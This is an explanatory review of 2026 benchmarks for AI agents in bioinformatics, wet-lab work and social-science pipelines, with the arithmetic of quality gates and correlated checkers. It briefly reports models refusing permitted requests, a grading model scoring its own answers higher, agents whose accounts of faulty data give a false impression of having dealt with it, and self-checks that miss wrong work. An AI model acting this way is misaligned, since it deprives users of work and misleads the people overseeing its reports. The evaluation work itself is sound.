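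One problem concerns an invented gene, DRX1, that causes disease only in children who inherit a faulty copy from both parents. A person of African ancestry has tested negative, and the agent must estimate the risk that this person and a partner drawn from a list conceive an affected child. The risk is

risk = *r* × *p* × 1/4,

where *r* is the chance that the person is a carrier despite the negative test and *p* is the share of carriers among the possible partners. The correct *r* is 0.0396 and the correct risk is 0.00277, which implies that about 28% of the partners are carriers.

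Most of the difficulty lies in finding *r* and *p*. If the test gives no false positives, *r* = *f*(1 − *s*) / (*f*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of carriers in the person's group and *s* is the share of carriers that the test detects. In this problem, the test often misses one type of mutation, a deletion, in people of African ancestry. Suppose that *f* is 10% and that the test detects 90% of carriers overall but only 65% in this group. An agent that uses the overall rate gets an *r* of 1.1%, less than a third of the correct 3.7%.

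The data contain other traps. Some stretches of DNA resemble the deletion but are harmless. Only some of the partners took the test, and they are not typical of the whole list. An agent that mishandles even one of these problems fails, because the grading gives no partial credit. Li and Ho defend this by arguing that a wrong final answer is no use to the person who has to act on it.

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of the problems on average, and its more expensive Pro version solved 31.5%. The best model from another company, Claude Opus 4.8, solved 16.0%. Results varied widely between problems. In up to ten attempts at each, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on 46% of the problems and succeeded at least half the time on 30%. OpenAI wrote the test, which could have favored its own models, but it used those models to make the problems harder, which would if anything have lowered their scores. It also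 gave 50 problems to the firm Artificial Analysis for independent testing.

Li and Ho found that failing agents often noticed a warning sign but didn't change the analysis enough. In one problem, the agent estimates how a gene variant affects the amount of a protein, using measurements of six fragments of that protein. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both discarded four faulty calibration runs. GPT-5.5 then averaged all six fragments, while GPT-5.6 Sol left out two because they responded differently to the variant. These examples come from selected runs and rely on the models' own accounts of what they did. Still, anyone who skims such accounts should be careful, since a remark about faulty data can give the impression that the agent has dealt with the problem.

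All these scores date from June 2026, and newer models probably do better. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) predicted that models might saturate the benchmark by the end of the year. Progress on other kinds of tasks is a poor guide to whether they will. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but the same model is barely ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on BixBench3.

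External reviewers estimated that a typical GeneBench-Pro problem would take an expert 20 to 40 hours, while an agent's attempt costs only several dollars. At that price, even a 30% success rate would be good value if wrong answers were easy to recognize, but in problems like DRX1 an understated risk looks as reasonable as the correct one.

### Real data with a known answer

Simulated data may lack some oddities of real experiments. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (April 2026) describes a way to test agents on real data without relying on another scientist's conclusions. The benchmark's 99 questions ask about facts established independently of the analysis, such as which gene the experimenters had disabled or which virus had infected a patient. The agent can use any method and is graded only on its final answer.

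Up to five experts tried each question, and at least one of them solved 76 of the 99. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.4% on those 76 and 23.5% on the 23 that no expert solved. Claude Mythos Preview scored 30% on the harder set. LLM Stats lists a score of 46.1% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That score is presumably for the harder questions, since Opus 4.6 scored about 65% on the two sets combined.

Each model attempted every question five times, and a single success was often luck. Among the questions that Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it succeeded in at least four attempts on 86% of those that people could solve, but on only 44% of the harder ones. Repeating an analysis is therefore an easy way to find unstable answers, but it won't catch a mistake that the agent makes every time, such as using the overall detection rate in the DRX1 problem.

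The method also limits which questions the benchmark can include. Researchers usually know which gene they disabled and analyze the data to find the effects, but the data rarely come with a recorded answer to that question.

### Whether a different result is an error

If an agent runs the same code on the same data and gets a different number, something has usually gone wrong, perhaps a missing file or an incompatible software version. But the difference may be harmless, as with the rounding problem in CORE-Bench. When the agent makes its own choices, a different result is much weaker evidence about the quality of its work.

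Koch and colleagues prescribed the methods in BixBench3 because an agent that chose a different but equally valid method could otherwise fail. The grading also treats the published files as correct, so if the original scientists had mixed up two samples, an agent that noticed and corrected the mistake would lose points.

Li and Ho argue that this problem makes many benchmarks based on real data look harder than they are. Suppose an analysis requires six choices, and a competent analyst has an 80% chance of making each one the same way as the published analysis. If the choices are independent, the analyst matches all six only 26% of the time. Some of the other 74% of analyses may be bad, but comparing them with the published result can't separate the bad ones from the good ones.

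Simulated data reduces the problem, though people can still write a wrong answer key. One reviewer of GeneBench-Pro found that the official solution to a problem incorrectly implemented the standard method it was meant to use. In another, the grader would have rejected a defensible way of handling uncertain ancestry. Li and Ho corrected both and withdrew two other problems with fatal flaws. But outside experts reviewed only 82 of the 129 problems, so the remaining 47 may well contain similar mistakes.

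Conflicting results are also normal in science without AI. Anthropic gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that works better for some patients than for others. A 2011 study linked patients' response to a genetic variant. A year later, researchers found no such effect in people with pre-diabetes, and then a meta-analysis of five groups of patients found a real but smaller effect. An agent that exactly reproduced the 2011 result would still have overstated the effect.

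Agreement can also be misleading because an agent that copies a number from an old results file matches it perfectly. Comparing intermediate files is more informative than comparing final answers. In the *tcer-1* task, if the agent's gene counts match the published ones but its list of changed genes does not, the difference arose in the statistical comparison or the cutoff, so a researcher can look there first. This works only if the original researchers published their intermediate files, so Koch and colleagues had to restrict BixBench3 to studies with at least four outputs available for comparison.

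## Everyday work in the wet lab

The agents in the previous section received their data as files, but somebody first had to produce it, usually in a wet lab. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) explains that scientists use wet labs to handle liquids, chemicals and biological samples, and dry labs for computing and data analysis. Much of the daily work in a wet lab is mental. A biologist interprets results, adapts instructions for new experiments, and decides which experiment to run next. Three benchmarks from the second half of 2026 each focus on one of these tasks. All three come from companies with a commercial interest in the results.

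### Reading raw results

On November 6, 2026, OpenAI released BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks drawn from real experiments and prepared with Ligo, a biotechnology company that designs enzymes. The agent receives raw results, such as microscope images or instrument readings, and has to interpret them, notice mistakes and judge whether the evidence is strong enough for a conclusion. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* argues that benchmarks built on images selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. This is a fair point, because researchers rarely publish unclear images such as smudged gels. Models read published figures very well in LABBench2 when given the image alone, but those figures had already been selected for publication.

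One task involves colony PCR, a quick way to check whether bacteria contain the right piece of DNA. To make bacteria that carry a new gene, a biologist puts the gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, then mixes the plasmids with bacteria and spreads the bacteria on a plate of nutrient jelly. Each surviving cell grows into a visible dot called a colony. Some colonies have the plasmid with the gene, and others have a plasmid that closed up without it, so the biologist uses colony PCR to test a few.

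1. PCR, a chemical copying reaction, makes millions of copies of the stretch of plasmid where the gene should be.
2. The biologist loads the copies into a slab of gel and applies a voltage, which pulls short pieces of DNA through the gel faster than long ones.
3. The copies from each colony form a band, and the biologist compares its position with a "ladder" of DNA pieces of known length.

In an invented example, the empty stretch is 300 base pairs long and the gene adds 1,000, so a colony with a band at 1,300 has the gene and one with a band at 300 doesn't. A control sample with no bacteria should show no band. If it does show one, something has contaminated the reaction and the other bands are suspect. Reading the bands correctly therefore requires knowing the experiment.

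DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese report on the benchmark, describes how GPT-6 Astra distinguished two band patterns but matched them to the wrong experimental identities, and so picked the wrong colony. A biologist who trusted this answer would grow the wrong bacteria and might not find out until someone sequenced their DNA.

In another task, Astra had to count colonies. It missed some, counted some empty spots as colonies, and ended about 12% above the reference count. These errors partly cancelled out, so Astra made more mistakes than the total suggests. On a plate of 100 colonies, for example, it could have missed 10 and added 22. A 12% error in one count is often tolerable when estimating how many bacteria a culture contains, because two plates that should each have 100 colonies differ by about 11 on average through chance alone. The errors would be a bigger problem if the agent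 marked colonies for a robot to pick, because some of the marks would be on empty spots.

Astra, at a setting that allows extra reasoning, earned 66.7% of the available points on average, compared with 43.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra lost about 41% fewer points. OpenAI cautions that the higher score doesn't mean the model can make reliable judgments in a laboratory. According to DeepTech, OpenAI still sees room for improvement in interpreting images, checking controls and applying the context of the experiment. The colony PCR mistake is an example of failing to apply that context.

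An agent's average share of points can also hide how few tasks it completes properly. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues) reports both measures for an earlier and broader test, which OpenAI announced in June 2026 in *Introducing LifeSciBench*. The test has 750 tasks written by 173 scientists, and 53% of the tasks come with files such as gel images, microscope images or raw instrument output. The best model, GPT-Rosalind, earned 57.6% of the points but passed only 36.1% of the tasks, where a pass requires at least 70% of a task's points. The test includes 171 tasks that none of the five models passed.

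In one LifeSciBench task, an answer can earn most of the points and still be of limited use. The model receives measurements of gene activity across a slice of a cervical tumor and has to identify which regions are tumor and recommend a targeted drug. Of the 76 points, 30 are for identifying the regions, 21 for naming possible drug targets and describing one of them, and 25 for the recommendation. A model that did everything except recommend a drug would get 51 points, or 67%, and fail. Astra's average on BioBasicsBench is almost exactly the same, but the two tests are too different to conclude that its answers there have similar gaps.

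OpenAI wrote both tests and makes the models that score highest on them. Independent evidence on image reading comes from *BIABench* (2026), which gives agents raw microscope images and a biologist's request, then compares their output with the published result. It finds that agents still fall short of experts in handling complex data, in reliability and in checking their own work.

### Adapting a protocol

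A protocol is the written procedure for an experiment, including amounts, temperatures and waiting times. Scientists often can't follow a published protocol exactly because they have a different instrument, lack one of the chemicals or work with another kind of cell. Changing one step is usually easy, but the change can disrupt a later step.

Suppose a protocol purifies a protein by letting it stick to nickel beads and then washing it off with a chemical called imidazole. The protein sticks too tightly, so a scientist doubles the imidazole. The next step estimates the amount of protein from how much ultraviolet light the sample absorbs, but imidazole also absorbs some. Unless the scientist also doubles the imidazole in the comparison sample, the reading will be too high, and any later step that needs a known amount of protein will get too little.

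In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from changes of this kind. They compared 96 published protocols with the versions that scientists had modified during real work, and turned the differences into 149 questions, each with a weighted list of points that a good answer should cover. At least two scientists with doctorates and three years' experience reviewed each question. The model receives the question and the published protocol, can search the web, and writes one answer.

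A grading model, GPT-5.6 Terra, gives each point on the list 0, 1 or 2. The score for an answer is

score = Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>*s*<sub>i</sub> / (2 Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>),

where *s*<sub>i</sub> is the grade for point *i* and *w*<sub>i</sub> is its weight. Each model tried every question ten times. The table gives the average score for one attempt and the expected score if somebody could always pick the best of the ten.

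| Model | One attempt | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.1% | 57.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 45.7% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.3% | 52.7% |
| Inkling | 39.4% | 54.1% |
| Grok 4.5 | 38.9% | 53.3% |
| GLM 5.2 | 36.9% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 34.1% | 47.6% |

Models lost some points for reasons unrelated to biology. GLM 5.2 returned badly formatted answers in 12.1% of attempts, and Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1% of requests. These attempts all scored zero. Counting only valid answers, GLM averaged about 42%, which would put it slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna.

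The scores also depend on the grader. When Claude Opus 5 regraded 20 of the tasks, the average score rose by 5.7 percentage points, and its own score rose the most, by 10.6. Sivakumar and colleagues call the differences between the two graders not significant, but the 95% interval for the average rise runs from 3.8 to 7.8 points, so the difference is real. The ranking hardly changed, so the finding that Opus 5 was the best of these models is more reliable than the finding that it covers 59% of what a good answer needs.

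The best-of-ten column is hard to use in practice because the benchmark uses its scoring list to select the best answer. A scientist without that list would have to recognize the best of the ten answers, and one who can do that reliably may not need much help with the protocol.

In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Singhal describes mistakes that models typically make. They assume that a measurement translates directly into a result without considering calibration, as in the imidazole example. They treat a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it isn't, and they miss small changes in physical technique that can ruin an experiment. Sivakumar and colleagues found that models reasoned comparatively well from evidence to a conclusion. They did worse when a question called for tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by experience and can't fully put into words, such as a sense of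 the most likely cause of a failure.

This pattern is plausible, since published protocols tend to leave out what their authors take for granted. But the benchmark covers more than adapting protocols. Only 14 of the 149 questions are mainly about changing a procedure. Another 38 are mainly about checking a plan, 35 about interpreting a measurement and 29 about finding out why something failed. Sivakumar and colleagues also chose difficult questions, so models may do better on the small adjustments that make up most of a lab's protocol work. No human experts took the test for comparison.

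All four researchers work at Benchling, whose software the scientists used to record their protocols. Benchling has more than 1,300 biotechnology companies as customers. In its post on the results, it offers to help companies evaluate and improve AI, so it benefits if customers believe current models need that help. But few organizations have records of what scientists actually changed, and a test made from those records is probably closer to daily work than questions that experts invent.

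The bigger gap is that nobody carried out the suggested changes. *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports an experiment in which OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio tested GPT-5's changes to a protocol for cloning, which means copying a piece of DNA by inserting it into bacteria. The changes made the protocol 79 times as efficient. This result is consistent with the mediocre BenchBench-Protocol scores, because a lab that can test many suggestions, like one that can test code, needs only an occasional good one. A scientist whose only tissue sample allows one attempt, however, needs the first suggestion to be right.

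### Choosing the next experiment

A failed script wastes a few minutes, but an experiment on living cells can take weeks, however fast the agent is. Good decisions therefore matter more in a wet lab than in most coding work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests this skill with 20 decisions from the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects. It is unrelated to LABBench2. Reilly and colleagues work at Gamow Labs, which offers to make more such tasks for AI developers and so gains from showing that agents need them.

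The agent receives the records that existed when the lab made its decision, but not the lab's interpretation or decision, and must commit to a next step. A grader then checks the answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the lab decided. Five agents attempted each task once.

| Agent | All criteria met | Core decisions | Experiment design | Median minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
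| GPT-6 Astra | 40.8% | 52% | 3% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.5% | 43% | 9% | 35 |
| Grok 4.7 | 29.6% | 30% | 0% | 14 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 28.2% | 26% | 3% | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.4% | 17% | 3% | 13 |

Across the five agents, answers met 47% of the criteria about what something is, such as what a measurement represents, but 21% of those that required choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. Reilly and colleagues conclude that agents "excel" at interpreting earlier experiments. That is too generous for a rate below one half, although the agents did much better at interpreting than at choosing.

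The evidence about choosing experiments also comes from very few cases. Tasks that require the agent to design something account for 61 of the 406 criteria, and each task has 20 to 22 criteria, so there are only three such tasks. Several criteria within a task can fail for the same reason, because an agent that chooses the wrong experiment will also describe the wrong controls. Most of the other tasks require an analysis, and their core decision may be about what the data support. This helps explain how Astra could get 52% of the core decisions right while meeting 3% of the criteria for experiment design.

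Reilly and colleagues then checked whether the failures came from missing knowledge. For five core decisions that every agent had got wrong, they added one sentence to the instructions, pointing Astra to evidence it already had. Astra got all five right, and its average score on those tasks rose from about 33% to 64%.

In one of these tasks, a lab was comparing four treatments that kill cells. One compound quickly produced by far the strongest sign of NF-κB signaling, a chain of reactions that cells use to respond to stress. The records didn't show whether the signaling caused the cells' death or merely accompanied it. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to find out, but ranked it second. With the added sentence "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander," Astra's score rose from 4 to 15 out of 20.

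Another task involved using Tn5, an enzyme that cuts DNA into fragments and attaches tags to them, to prepare DNA for sequencing. The lab had tried different enzyme amounts and reaction times and measured the fragment sizes. All five agents chose the condition whose most common fragment was 238 base pairs long. The lab chose one where it was 210 base pairs long, because the agents' choice had left many poorly cut fragments of more than 1,000 base pairs. When given a hint to judge the whole range of sizes, Astra chose the lab's condition, but its score on the task rose only from 35% to 40%.

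The hints add no biology, so they support the view that Astra had the knowledge and failed to apply it. But each hinted task ran only once, and some might have succeeded on a second attempt without the hint. The person who wrote each hint also knew the answer. A lab could add "judge the whole range of sizes" to its standing instructions, since the rule applies to every measurement of this kind. But with fifty such rules, the agent would again have to work out which one matters for each decision, which is close to the skill it lacked.

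### Whether the lab's choice is the right standard

LabBench treats the lab's decision as the correct answer, so an agent that improves on the original work loses points, as in BixBench3. Labs also choose experiments for reasons that may not appear in the records, such as an available machine, a chemical already in the freezer or a colleague who knows the method. GeneBench-Pro avoided a similar problem by using simulated data, but nobody can simulate a living cell well enough to learn which experiment would have been most informative.

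Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American that "there's no right answer" to a request such as designing the optimal experiment. Jiao calls this a "hard-hard problem" because a solution is difficult both to produce and to verify.

The objection is stronger for some LabBench tasks than for others. In the Tn5 task, the lab had a visible reason for its choice, and an expert looking at the two measurements would probably agree with it. The NF-κB task is more debatable. Its title is "Next two experiments", so a lab that followed the four agents that ranked the test second would still have run it. If the lab could run both experiments at the same time, the order would matter little in practice, yet it accounts for much of the gap between a poor score and a good one.

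Biologists verified every LabBench task, which should remove decisions that make no sense. A more informative check would be to give the same records to several experienced biologists who don't know what the lab did. If they agreed with the lab 90% of the time, the agents' low scores would indicate poor judgment, but if they agreed only half the time, the benchmark would partly measure how well an agent can guess one lab's habits. For now, LabBench gives good evidence that agents choose differently from this kind of lab and weaker evidence that they choose worse.

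### What robots can carry out

An agent can also order experiments from an automated laboratory. Some companies run these as "cloud laboratories" that customers control over the internet. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), GPT-5 designed experiments for robots at the company Ginkgo Bioworks. The goal was to make a protein more cheaply in a liquid that contains the working parts of cells but no living cells. Over six rounds, the robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the best one cut the production cost by 40%. The team used a protein that glows green, so each result was quick and easy to read.

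AI Scientists' Last Exam, a benchmark that an international group released in November 2026, connected seven models to two automated laboratories and ran 4,079 real experiments. The equipment mixed solutions and measured properties such as color and acidity. The group chose this kind of chemistry because it is cheap, fast and easy to repeat. Most lab work is less convenient, and the results don't cover growing cells or dissecting tissue. Even in these experiments, liquids were sometimes hard to handle. In a task that required dispensing exact amounts of resin, the share of attempts that met the target fell from 86.9% to 32.9% as the resin got thicker, DeepTech reports.

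The models also did much worse with real equipment than in simulation. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 at optimizing recipes in a simulated lab and 16.46 in real labs. In one task, the model had 12 rounds to match a target color. Three of 54 runs in Sydney met the standard with four ingredients, and none of 54 did with eight.

Partway through some runs, the group secretly made the robot dispense slightly wrong amounts. Models got back to the target in 12 of the 20 affected runs. Claude repeated an old recipe, got a different result and correctly concluded that something had changed. But it kept combining measurements from before and after the change, and recovered only in the last round. Kimi noticed a similar inconsistency, attributed it to noise and never recovered. A technician can check for this fault directly by having the robot dispense water onto a scale.

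## A social science project divided into 26 agent skills

Most of the agents described so far did one kind of work, such as screening abstracts, rebuilding an analysis or reading a gel. A finished study combines many kinds, and each step has to produce something the next can use. Yongjun Zhang, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, built scholar-skill to take a social science project through the whole sequence, and describes it in *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*. The system is a plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for running Claude as an agent. Each of its 26 skills is a set of written instructions for one job, with reference documents, code templates and a checklist. One skill, the orchestrator, runs the others in 18 phases.

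The work has to pass checks, called quality gates, before it can move to the next step. The March 2026 version of scholar-skill has 53 gate items and five hard stops, where the project can't continue until the work meets a minimum standard. The version from a month earlier had 23 skills, 17 phases, 43 gate items and three hard stops, which covered data safety, citations and ethics.

### One project from question to submission

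Suppose a sociologist uses scholar-skill to study whether paid family leave laws keep mothers in work. Some American states have passed such laws, in different years, and others have not.

1. The idea skill turns the hunch into a testable question, lists the variables and derives hypotheses. Five agents with different roles, including a methodologist and a skeptic, criticize the candidate questions. The sociologist picks one.
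2. The literature skill searches the sociologist's own reference library and drafts a review of about 1,200 words. A search log records the searches, and references that the system has verified go into a "Verified Citation Pool".
3. The causal skill draws a diagram of causes and effects and proposes one of eight methods. Here it would probably suggest difference-in-differences, which compares the change in states that passed a law with the change in states that didn't. It writes the code and lists the assumptions, and the sociologist decides whether the method fits.
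4. Before any data reaches Claude, a script on the sociologist's computer scans the files for personal information. Data safety is one of the hard stops.
5. Agents download public census data and run the regressions in parallel. A registry lists the tables and figures they produce.
6. The writing skill drafts the paper section by section, citing works from the pool. Another five agents review each section, and the sociologist has to confirm it before the skill moves on.
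7. Three or four agents play journal reviewers and sort their objections by importance and feasibility. Other agents run any extra analyses that the objections call for.
8. The replication skill reruns the code in a clean environment and traces every table, figure and number in the text to a script. The ethics skill drafts a disclosure of AI use, and the sociologist submits the paper.

A full run costs five to fifteen dollars in model fees. *Spark-to-Paper*, which describes a similar set of skills for writing papers, reports an average of $8.10 and 3.2 hours per manuscript.

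The search log, the citation pool and the registry matter because handovers between agents are a weak point. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) reports that in many pipelines each agent receives only the previous agent's text, without the sources behind it, so later agents can't tell an invented number from a real one. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) finds that pipelines lose up to 40 points of accuracy at handovers, so dividing a project into 26 parts can reduce accuracy. Scholar-skill's records should limit this loss, because a later agent or the sociologist can trace a sentence back to the search, paper or table behind it. Zhang offers a conceptual framework and no empirical test, so it is unknown how much the records help.

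The citation pool is the most concrete of the three. To verify a reference, the system searches the researcher's library, then the databases Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and finally the web. This should stop most invented references, but not the misuse of real ones.

The researcher's approvals are harder to assess. Zhang contrasts a researcher who asks for five candidate questions and chooses the most interesting with one who accepts the first suggestion without evaluating it. Only the first uses the system as Zhang intends, but both would leave the same record of confirmation.

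### Codifiable and tacit work

*Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* sorts research tasks by whether they are codifiable and how much tacit knowledge they require. A task is codifiable if people can write it down as explicit rules that someone else could follow. Tacit knowledge includes things like a sense of which questions a field considers settled. Zhang combines the two properties into four types of task, which the table applies to the leave project.

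| Type | Automation potential | Tacit knowledge needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | High | Low | Running the regressions and plotting the results |
| Communication | Medium to high | Medium | Drafting a reply to a reviewer |
| Planning | Medium | High | Choosing difference-in-differences over another method |
| Formulation | Low | Very high | Noticing that existing theories of work and family miss something |

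Zhang calls communication the "dangerous middle zone", because the drafts look good and may contain errors that only an expert would notice.

The paper's main claim is that every stage of research includes both work that can be delegated to an agent and work that can't. In the analysis stage of the leave project, for example, difference-in-differences assumes that, without the laws, mothers' employment would have changed by the same amount in both groups of states. An agent can write the code, run it and plot the trends from before the laws. But the states that passed leave laws may also have expanded childcare in the same years, and somebody has to know enough about those states to suspect it. In the literature stage, an agent can find and summarize 200 papers on family leave but can't tell the sociologist whether the leading scholars are tired of the topic.

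Feng and Liu instead divide the labour by stage. In *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), people supply the ideas and control quality, while agents review the literature, write the code, analyze the data and draft the text. But their table labels each of these four agent tasks with a qualifier such as "human-guided" or "human-reviewed", so it too has people and agents working within the same stage, without specifying who does what.

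*When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) is more specific, in an example about social surveys. The researcher defines the purpose, the concepts and the final questionnaire. An AI interviewer may adjust the wording, ask follow-up questions and make an initial pass over the responses. But researchers should do the first round of protocol design and coding themselves, because seeing an agent's version first would anchor their judgment. This adds something that Zhang's two properties leave out, namely the order in which people and agents work. Scholar-skill usually presents its options first and asks the researcher afterwards. (Zhang does advise researchers to write a first draft now and then before they read the agent's.)

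The boundary claim is probably right, but it could hardly be wrong, because any stage divided finely enough contains a decision that needs judgment, as cleaning the survey file did at the start of this account. A laboratory planning its staffing would want to know how much of each stage falls on each side of the boundary, and the framework does not estimate this.

Using two properties also adds less than the framework suggests. Across Zhang's four types, the need for tacit knowledge rises steadily as automation potential falls, so a single scale would put them in the same order. Recognizing a protest in a photograph, by contrast, is very hard to write down as rules but needs little inside knowledge of a field, and scholar-skill itself includes tools that classify images. Language models and image models learn from examples, so a lack of explicit rules doesn't necessarily stop them. Zhang's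 diagram of the four types uses "automation potential" as an axis in place of codifiability, which assumes what the framework is supposed to predict.

### Whether the boundary will stay where it is

All of Zhang's evidence comes from one system, which Zhang built and used to help prepare the paper. Zhang acknowledges that the system may not be typical and that nobody has tested the framework in user studies or controlled experiments. The wet-lab results give the framework some outside support, since models did worse on BenchBench-Protocol questions that required tacit knowledge.

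Better models could move the boundary, and Claude models improved within months on Anthropic's test of choosing the next research step. Zhang's own sources are also mixed on originality. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* cites a large evaluation in which language models' ideas were rated more novel than experts' ideas but less feasible. Zhang replies that this novelty comes from recombining existing ideas, and that models can't make the conceptual leap that changes a field. That may be true, but Zhang more or less concedes that most published research doesn't change a field either.

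Some knowledge that seems tacit just hasn't been written down. When people write it down, agents can do more of the research without any change in the models. For example, if the sociologist adds to a skill a list of the other family policies each state adopted, an agent can look up part of what it needs to judge whether trends are comparable.

The boundary has arguably already moved within scholar-skill. In the March version, agents do all the analysis when data are available. They run the robustness checks that simulated reviewers request and estimate whether a study has enough data to detect an effect, known as its statistical power. That estimate depends on a guess about the size of the effect, and a good guess requires knowledge of the field. Some of this work looks more like planning than execution under Zhang's own classification.

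### A design that leaves less to the model

Scholar-skill lets Claude write new code for each project. By contrast, the system in *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (Balis, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model only to interpret the user's request. Its other two layers are documents that supply expert knowledge and fixed code that builds the workflow, which is the full list of processing steps and the order in which a computing cluster runs them. The system analyzes data from 1000 Genomes, a public collection of human DNA.

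Suppose a geneticist asks for a comparison of the HLA region, which is important in immunity, between Europeans and Africans.

1. The language model translates the request into a "structured intent", a short form with fields for populations, chromosomes and regions. It consults documents called Skills, in which experts have written that "European" corresponds to the code EUR and where on chromosome 6 the HLA region starts and ends.
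2. The geneticist approves, corrects or rejects the plan.
3. Software downloads the relevant stretch of DNA and measures how much data there is.
4. Fixed code generates the workflow from the intent and the measurements. The language model has no part in this step.
5. The geneticist sees the number of tasks and the expected running time, and approves again before the work starts.

The same intent always produces the same workflow. The geneticist can also check the intent easily by reading a few fields to see whether the system has the right populations, whereas an error in freshly written code could be on any line.

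In a test with 150 requests, Claude Opus 4.6 filled in every field correctly 44% of the time without the Skills and 83% with them. A table of population codes and gene locations accounts for most of the gain. With the Skills, all three models tested got every request right when the request used exact codes or common names. Opus got 87% right when it had to infer the genes from a disease name, and 57% when the request contained invalid terms. Opus also generated the requests, which could have helped it, though a genomics specialist checked them.

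A repeatable workflow can therefore still be wrong. If the model picks the wrong population, the fixed code will build the same wrong workflow every time. *PlanCompiler* (2026), which describes another design of this kind, similarly says that fixed code can rule out structural errors, but that a wrong parameter still requires human review, a test or a repair. The language model may also translate the same request differently on another day, so only the steps after the intent are fully repeatable.

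Results are much less repeatable when agents write their own analysis. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that results differed between runs even with identical settings, although it tested only one task and didn't let the models revise their code. Bertran and colleagues had many agents test one hypothesis on one dataset. According to the summary in *ForkSCOPE* (2026), the agents' conclusions varied about as much as those of human teams in similar studies, even though an AI reviewer approved the methods in 86% of the reports.

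Human analysts therefore set a low standard for repeatability. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) used the well-known question of whether soccer players with darker skin receive more red cards. The answer was yes in 76% of the human analyses and 86% of the agents' analyses. Fixed code would give the same answer every time, but only because its programmer had already made the debatable choices. For a question like this one, a researcher could learn more from several runs in which the agent makes those choices itself, since they show how much the answer depends on them.

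The fixed design is less flexible. It covers 26 populations, 24 chromosomes and eight named regions, and Balis and colleagues say that each new field needs its own Skills and its own generator. The sociologist studying family leave couldn't use it. Building a generator makes much more sense for an analysis that a laboratory repeats every week than for a study that somebody will do once. A project can combine the two designs, and scholar-skill partly does, since its scan for personal information relies on fixed patterns rather than Claude's judgment.

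### How errors add up, and what gates can do

A quality gate after each step can considerably improve the 60% chance that ten independent steps, each with a 95% success rate, all end correctly. Let *e* be the chance of an error in one step and *g* the share of errors that the gate catches and the agent then fixes. The chance that *n* steps all end correctly is

P = (1 − *e*(1 − *g*))<sup>*n*</sup>.

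With *e* at 5% and *g* at 80%, one step in a hundred still ends wrong, so the chance that ten steps all end correctly is 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 90%.

The 95% success rate is an assumption, but real steps can be in that range. *GraphFlow* (2026) measured 97.08% for creating orders in a medical records system, which implies about a 74% chance that ten such operations in a row all succeed. It also explains that the true figure could be higher or lower, because one broken login can make many operations fail together, while a retry or a person stepping in can fix a failed operation.

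Early errors also do more damage. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025), most of the failures that a pipeline never recovered from began with a bad plan in the first step. In BixBench3, too, the files furthest from the raw data passed least often. In the leave project, the sociologist's choice of question and method therefore deserves more time than, say, the eighth round of confirmation on a draft.

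Gates work best soon after the error. *The Hallucination Snowball* tested a pipeline that handles financial figures. With a gate only at the end, 58.4% of invented facts survived, compared with 16.2% with a gate at each handover. The chance that a gate missed an invented fact rose from about 25% at the earliest handover to 89% at the last, presumably because later agents had built more text around it. The extra gates made the final text somewhat less consistent.

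To fix 80% of errors, a gate must both detect and repair them. Detection can exceed 80% for some kinds of error. In *Spark-to-Paper*'s own test, detection of fabricated content rose from 14% for a draft written in one pass to 92% with the full set of checks. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that checked their own work on command-line tasks. The agents almost always ran a check, but they detected only 61% of their wrong solutions and repaired 49% of those, so they fixed about 30% overall. With *g* at 30%, the chance of getting ten steps right is 70%, much closer to the result with no gates than to the hoped-for 90%. Those tasks were hard, so an agent might do better on simpler steps.

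Self-checks also raise false alarms. In the same study, about 9% of correct solutions failed the agent's check. If 95 of 100 steps are correct, the check would raise roughly nine false alarms for every three real errors it found.

### Checkers that share the agent's blind spots

A second gate helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. If each gate independently misses 20% of errors, the two together miss 4%. But a gate could also miss 20% because it always catches four kinds of error and never catches a fifth, in which case a second gate of the same type would miss the same errors.

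Real checkers are somewhere in between. If each of two checkers misses a share *m* of errors and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

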